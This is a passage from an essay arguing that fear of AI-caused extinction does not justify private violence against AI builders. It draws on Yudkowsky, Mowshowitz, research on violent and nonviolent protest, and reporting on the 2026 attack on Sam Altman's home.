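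A government is in a better position than a private individual to stop dangerous work. A legislature can hear both sides, ban the work and send inspectors to enforce the ban, and a company can challenge the ban in court. If the ban is a mistake, a later legislature can repeal it, but nobody can reverse a killing.

### Private judgement of a disputed danger

Even a person who believed that she could meet every condition would have reason to distrust her judgement. The victim of a mugging and any witness can see the knife, but the would-be defender against a disputed technology has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, how much one person's work adds to it and how everyone else would react to an attack. Experts disagree about the first, and the other two are hardly easier to estimate. She is also likely to be frightened or angry, and to have spent a long time with people who share her view.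 Friends who disagree cannot correct her, because she has to hide her plan from them.

If sincere belief gave her permission to act, it would give others the same permission. People who believe that delaying AI will cause millions of deaths by holding up cures could attack the officials who wrote safety rules or the campaigners who asked for them. Manson describes an argument from the animal rights literature, also made in the language of just war, that most American citizens are legitimate targets because they eat meat and support research on animals. No rule can permit force only to those who are right about a danger, because those who are wrong are also sure they are right.

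McMahan raises a similar worry about states. If governments accept prevention as a reason for war, almost any aggressor can use it as a pretext, and countries that fear a preventive attack have a reason to strike first. Private violence would have similar effects. Companies would hire guards and become more secretive, and their staff would have reason to see every critic as a possible attacker.

Lazar says that most philosophers who reject Walzer's moral theory would still keep the laws of war that it supports. They think morality forbids much of what those laws permit, but they accept that stricter laws would not win wide agreement and that trying to change the existing ones would undermine their authority, with disastrous results. The rule against private violence deserves at least as much loyalty, even from someone who can imagine an exception to it. In her imagined case, she can stipulate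 that the danger is real, that one act would end it and that nothing else would work. If she were deciding whether to carry out a real attack, she would have only her own opinion that all three were true, and other people would die if she were mistaken.

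## Whether fear of catastrophe commits anyone to violence

Many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction also condemn violence against the people who build it. Some of their opponents say that nobody can sincerely do both. They argue that if the builders were really about to kill everyone, using force to stop them would be self-defence. Anyone who believed the warning should then support force, so the people who condemn force must not believe the warning.

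In April 2026, after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, people argued forcefully that fearing extinction from AI commits a person to supporting violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is himself worried about extinction, collected many examples from social media in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One person he quotes told critics of AI to "have the courage of your convictions" or be quiet. Another found it incoherent to say that a man is going to cause human extinction but that nobody may use force to stop him. A third called the critics cowards who believe in nothing.

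Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The critics say that the builders will probably kill everyone.
2. People may use force against someone who is about to kill them.
3. So if the critics are right, people may use force against the builders.
4. The critics deny that anyone may do so.
5. So the critics do not believe what they say, or they secretly approve of violence.

Step 3 does not follow, because step 2 leaves out the conditions for defensive force, such as necessity and proportionality. A critic can be certain of the catastrophe and still think that attacking a builder would not meet those conditions.

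The same reasoning would also count against those supporters of AI who think that every day of delay causes 170,000 deaths. Few of them attack the officials who write safety rules, yet nobody concludes that the rest are lying about the deaths.

People sometimes argue that AI must be safe because a real danger of extinction would justify terrible acts. Yudkowsky (2026) mocks this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* by imagining laws of physics that check whether a fact could be used to argue for violence before allowing it to be true.

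Part of the charge is fair, since a belief this serious should show in how a person lives. Mowshowitz quotes a joke about people who fear AI but pay an AI company $200 a month. If someone puts the chance of extinction at one in ten but takes a job on Larkfield's sales team because the office is near her flat, her friends have reason to doubt that she believes it. But many critics act on their belief without hurting anybody. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking a door.

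### Why attacking one person or company would not stop AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote his essay soon after the attack on Altman's home, has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. He thinks it would kill everyone, so if the charge is sound, it applies to him more than to almost anyone.

Yudkowsky replies that unlawful violence could not prevent the disaster. A ban on superintelligence has to hold everywhere, because a system built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world. Attacking one person would not stop everyone else from working on it. He thinks that if the head of a leading AI laboratory tried to shut it down, its owners would replace that person. If the owners shut it down, the researchers would join other companies. Rivals would buy a ruined company's computer chips, since the chipmaker Nvidia cannot make enough to meet demand. If one researcher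 never made her next discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

Yudkowsky contrasts this with campaigns in which partial success has partial value. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. But if superintelligence is going to kill everyone, stopping 5% of AI research saves no one and delays the deaths by less than 5%, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it.

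That is a little too strong. A delay might give governments time to agree on the treaty Yudkowsky wants, so slowing the research slightly could lower the risk slightly. If small contributions were worthless, it would also be pointless for a researcher to resign. Small and uncertain benefits can justify some acts but not others. A tiny chance of doing good is reason enough for a researcher to resign, since she takes nothing from her employer that it has a right to keep, but it comes nowhere near justifying an attack that injures or kills somebody.

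Yudkowsky adds that being more certain of the danger would not make an attack more effective. In his example, parents who are completely sure that their child has terminal cancer still have no reason to kill puppies, because that wouldn't cure the cancer. One reader of his essay objected that no attacker would recognise himself in this example, because an attacker believes that his victim helps to cause the danger. The reader suggested comparing him instead to a father who attacks smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from returning. Smoking does cause cancer, but hurting smokers would not make her safer.

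Another reader thought an attacker might hope to frighten the whole industry rather than remove one person. Pointing out that individuals can be replaced is not a sufficient reply, since fear could also deter their replacements. But the companies can afford protection. AlterNet reports that SpaceX paid $4 million in a year to Elon Musk's private security firm, twice what it had paid two years earlier. The attacker would also have to frighten researchers in every country that can build advanced AI, including countries where they work in secret. And the plan could work only by terrorising thousands of people, most of whom have little influence over what their companies do.

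Some of the people who build AI are also the critics' best allies. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the petition asking for help in slowing development. Any treaty would need people like them to tell inspectors when a company is cheating, and they are less likely to do so if they think its supporters might hurt them.

Yudkowsky also tells young readers tempted by the taunts that if the people who mock critics for being peaceful thought violence would slow AI, they would be afraid of it, not eager to provoke it. This is shrewd about why people taunt, but it is weak evidence about what violence achieves. The taunters may be wrong about what would help them, and many probably just want to win an argument.

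### What research finds about violent and peaceful campaigns

Yudkowsky also says that nonviolent movements statistically succeed more often than violent ones, especially in countries with a working police force. The best-known figures come from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, whose *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that peaceful campaigns attract far more people. Parents and pensioners can join a march or a strike, but few would join an armed group, and soldiers are less willing to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives.

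We can infer little about AI from these figures, because the campaigns all aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence, not to ban a technology. Campaigners may also have chosen peaceful methods in places where they already had a good chance of winning. Many of the campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan count as nonviolent included some rioting. Success rates have also since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

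Orazani and colleagues (2021), in *Social Movement Strategy (Nonviolent vs. Violent) and the Garnering of Third-Party Support*, combined the results of experiments in which people read about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. Reading about peaceful protest made people more favourable to the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.25), which researchers usually call a small effect. Violent protest had no statistically significant effect (*d* = −0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.12).

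The experiments support the claim that peaceful protest wins sympathy and violent protest does not. They don't prove the stronger claim that violence backfires, because the interval includes a modest loss of support, no change and a small gain. The results apply only to people who have just read an article, who might react differently to violence in their own city.

Studies of real voters also disagree. Omar Wasow (2020), in *Agenda Seeding*, used differences in rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April 1968, since people riot less in the rain. He concluded that the riots moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. But Enos, Kaufman and Sands (2019), in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?*, found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing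 to pay for public schools after the 1992 riot. Both studies are about thousands of people rioting over a widely shared grievance, which is very different from one man attacking a house.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protest was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones do not, but gave only a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. Another commenter thought even this was too confident, because movements that succeed through violence can frighten people into not calling them violent, and academics may be reluctant to write or publish a paper that finds violence effective. These doubts are reasonable, and they count against Mowshowitz's claim that nothing hurts a cause more than violence. But they do not help to defend an attack on an AI builder. The case against such an attack rests mainly on how the industry works, where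 someone else would take over the victim's job whatever the public thought.

### Whether "it would not work" is too weak a reason

If a cashier says she doesn't steal from the till because the shop has good cameras, she may be telling the truth, but her employer will wonder what she'd do if the cameras broke. People feel a similar unease when a critic of AI explains at length that violence would fail, without adding that it would be wrong.

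Mowshowitz calls political violence immoral as well as ineffective, and says that it would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks other critics dwell on its ineffectiveness because people might not already know about that, whereas nearly everyone agrees that it is immoral. If someone gives only one of her reasons for not committing murder, he finds it absurd to conclude that she would commit it.

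He is right that the conclusion does not follow, but the cashier's employer isn't being absurd. The reason to give against violence depends on the audience. A man tempted to attack someone may have persuaded himself that morality is on his side, so the practical reason, that violence would not work, is more likely to stop him. The public and the people who might be attacked need to hear that the critic would reject violence even if it worked.

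Opponents of abortion show that people can sincerely believe a practice kills and still reject violence to stop it. Many of them believe that each abortion kills a child. Even a local success would matter to them, since, as Yudkowsky points out, one state's ban might prevent a thousand abortions a year. Yet the great majority condemn attacks on doctors. If the consistency charge were sound, millions of people would not believe what they have said all their lives. More likely, they think some means are wrong whatever the gain.

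One explanation of why they are wrong is that the victim still has her right not to be harmed. Another is that some rules bind people even when breaking them seems useful. Yudkowsky defended such rules in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), arguing that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that they should break the rules for everyone's benefit when doing so would really benefit themselves. So a person who concludes that a murder would save the world should suspect her own reasoning. R. M. Hare reached a similar view in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Although he was a utilitarian, he thought people should follow firm rules in everyday life because they rarely have enough information, or enough distance from their own interests, to calculate well.

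Another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, had called this kind of thing "rule worship". He thought it irrational to keep a rule meant to save lives when breaking it would save more.

A man who has resolved never to drive home after drinking may feel perfectly able to drive after four glasses of wine. That feeling gives him no reason to make an exception, because wine causes it, and he made the rule for this situation. Fear and anger can distort a person's judgement about violence in much the same way. Smart's objection is about cases in which breaking the rule really would be better. But people deciding whether to break a rule can only act on their belief that breaking it would be better, and the rule exists because this belief is so often false.

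Mowshowitz allows no political violence except the state's enforcement of the law. Taken literally, this rule would condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944. But Mowshowitz is writing about countries where people can vote, sue and publish, and in those countries the rule needs no exception for AI.

### Lawful force and air strikes on data centres

Yudkowsky does support one kind of force, the enforcement of a treaty by states. The treaty he proposes would keep the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Opponents say this makes him an advocate of violence.

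Yudkowsky answers that lawful force, in a country that works well, is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a few sources, such as the city and the state, whose rules people can learn. A woman who pays her taxes knows nobody will jail her for not paying. He grants that laws can be terribly unjust, like one that makes a peasant hand over two-thirds of his harvest, but even the peasant is better off if he knows what he must do to be left alone. Under the treaty, a builder who stops building would be safe. If private people used force instead, he could not tell who might attack him, for what, or whether stopping would satisfy them.

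The difficult case is a country that rejects the treaty and builds its own data centre. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents have often shortened this to a call for bombing data centres, which leaves out the governments and the ban they would be enforcing. In the 2026 essay he says that diplomacy should come first and the weapons should be conventional. He would accept a strike even on nuclear-armed North Korea, because he doubts it would respond with nuclear weapons and thinks a superintelligence would be worse.

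One of the people Mowshowitz quotes is mistaken in arguing that anyone who accepts this can have only practical reasons for rejecting smaller acts of violence. Governments have authority to use force that private citizens do not. Most people who think their country is entitled to go to war to stop an invasion would be appalled if a neighbour set off to fight a war on his own.

But the air strike is a hard case for Yudkowsky's distinction, because the North Korean government could predict and avoid it, while a technician on the night shift might never have heard the warnings and might not be free to leave. Predictability makes force less frightening, but not necessarily just. A strike would also have to meet the ordinary conditions for going to war, and the risk of a nuclear reply makes proportionality very hard to judge. Someone who thinks a strike would fail those conditions can still support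 the treaty and want governments to enforce it through inspections, export controls and sanctions.

### When governments fail to act

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was justified because Parliament kept to norms the king was breaking. The reader added that states can be capricious too, and that people who have no other recourse will sometimes defend themselves. Other readers cited the American and Russian revolutions as proof that violence sometimes succeeds.

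This is a good objection to anyone who thinks force is legitimate whenever a government uses it, but it doesn't justify a private attacker. Parliament and the American Continental Congress were assemblies that argued in public and claimed to speak for the people who had chosen their members. Someone who decides alone whom to attack has nobody's authority and answers to no one. One commenter replied that political violence makes sense only when people have no alternative, such as elections. Another pointed out that violent uprisings tend to give power to those who are best at violence, whose aims may be very different from those of the people who started the uprising.

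People worry more that governments will be slow to act on AI, or that rich companies will persuade them to do nothing, than that governments are tyrannical. Either could happen, but people who lose a vote can still vote, campaign again, sue, strike, or break a law openly and accept the penalty. Violence would be no more effective if governments failed to act.

Yudkowsky cites the control of nuclear weapons as a historical example. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought that only a world dictatorship could keep these weapons from spreading. Those who feared nuclear war built a coalition instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to show how worried they were. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of the bomb even though they hated each other.

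The example is encouraging, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, twenty-three years after Hiroshima and six years after the Cuban missile crisis. By then everyone had seen what the weapon could do. Critics who think the first AI catastrophe could leave no chance to respond cannot wait for such a demonstration, so they need the public's trust while they ask governments to act early.

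### The attack on Altman's home

Someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's San Francisco house on 10 April 2026. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, and prosecutors allege that he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters with the people inside. They say he had written about his opposition to AI companies and was carrying a list of their executives.

His lawyers dispute much of this. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that they called the case "a property crime at best". In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Newsday (2026), and he also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which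 lets some defendants have treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

If his lawyer is right, the case is weak evidence of what a belief in AI risk leads people who are well to do. It does show why speakers should remember that someone in their audience may be unwell.

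Two days after the attack, police arrested two other people over a gunshot, and The San Francisco Standard reported that Altman's home appeared to have been the target again. OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman. Mowshowitz was appalled that the newspaper printed Altman's address and a photograph of the house in a story about people attacking it.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, condemned the attack without reservation. According to Mowshowitz, the suspect had no role in the organisation but had posted 34 messages in its public chat forum, none of which explicitly called for violence. He does not hold PauseAI responsible for everyone who joins a public forum, but he criticises the group for saying in its statement that the attack showed why the world needs a thriving pause movement. He also thought a statement from Guido Reichstadter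 of Stop AI was quite bad.

His complaint about PauseAI seems half right. A group should probably not use a firebombing to advertise itself. But someone has to tell frightened people that they can do something peaceful.

Mowshowitz also wants critics to stop calling builders evil or murderers, and to stop saying that the companies brought an attack on themselves, even if they think it is true. He would let them say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that claim is about cause and effect and blames nobody. Geoffrey Miller, whose campaign of stigma relies on the word "evil", could hardly accept this. But Mowshowitz's rule still allows grave accusations, such as that it is reckless and indefensible for Larkfield's founder to run a one-in-ten risk of extinction. That accusation suggests that a legislature or a court, rather than a man with a firebomb, should stop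 him.

### Whether warnings about AI feed extremism

Other attacks in 2026 had some connection with technology. Early on 6 April, a man fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis city councillor who had backed a new data centre, and left a note opposing such centres. The councillor and his son were unhurt. Abrams (2026) points out in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many local people had objected loudly to the project, but only one turned to violence.

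On 18 May two teenagers murdered three people at a mosque in San Diego and then killed themselves. Abrams's *In the Worldview of the San Diego Mosque Shooters* argues that commentators have paid too little attention to the killers' fear of technology. But by her own account they also drew on neo-Nazism, hatred of women and nihilism. They chose to attack a mosque, so technology was probably not their main concern.

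These cases fit poorly with the theory that warnings of extinction cause violence. The Indianapolis gunman apparently objected to a building, and the San Diego killers seem to have been driven more by hatred of Muslims than by hatred of machines. After the attack on Altman's home, the approval that most alarmed Mowshowitz came in comments on an Instagram post, from people with no connection to debates about AI risk. It reminded him of how people cheered the murder of a health insurance executive.

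Terrorism researchers are trying to work out whether the attacks will become a pattern. McCabe (2026), in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged. GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use the internet, distinguishes two kinds of movement in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026). Some movements aim solely to destroy technology, or one kind of it, while others are older extremist movements that have added technology to their list of enemies. GNET traces the first kind to Theodore Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who thought the industrial system was beyond human control.

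GNET also cites a study that found a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This does not show that fear makes people support violence, because people who distrust every institution may be more likely both to fear technology and to approve of violence. Also, far more people say in surveys that violence can be justified than ever commit it.

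Builders may contribute to the problem when they describe advanced AI as inevitable. An executive who tells the public that nobody can stop the technology agrees with Kaczynski that people have lost control of it, though he draws the opposite lesson. A frightened listener who believes the executive will think voting and marching are a waste of time. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told The Guardian, as AlterNet reports, that when the authorities are too busy or indifferent to regulate, the people affected will take action themselves. If so, a builder who wants to be safe has a selfish reason to support regulation, or at least to stop saying it cannot work.

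Some officials and commentators conclude that people should stop saying AI might end humanity. Mowshowitz quotes one who called the firebombing "insane behavior" and said that those who promote the idea are contributing to such behavior. Others use the term "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes violence by some unknown person more likely without asking anyone to commit it.

A warning of catastrophe could move somebody to violence, so the speaker should take care. But almost any serious accusation could do the same, including a newspaper's report that a factory has poisoned a river. And if nobody may mention a danger, people cannot ask a government to prevent it. Under the American case *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish a speaker for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Yudkowsky thinks that,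 beyond obeying that law, the leaders of a movement owe it to the public to ask their followers to stay peaceful. He adds that nobody can expect them to succeed every time, because some people in any large population are mentally ill.

The police may find it difficult to tell campaigners from extremists. According to Gizmodo, WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres. Many of the reports appear to link opposition to AI with possible domestic terrorism. The agencies do have some real threats to worry about. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security, found some of the most threatening language in local disputes over data centres. Most of it was directed at the buildings, but vitriolic campaigns often targeted local officials too.

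Even so, *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem. The police should investigate a man who threatens a councillor, because that is a crime. But a woman who tells the councillor at a public meeting that AI could kill her children is doing what Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz ask frightened people to do. If the police open a file on her too, her neighbours may conclude that speaking at meetings is no safer than breaking the law.
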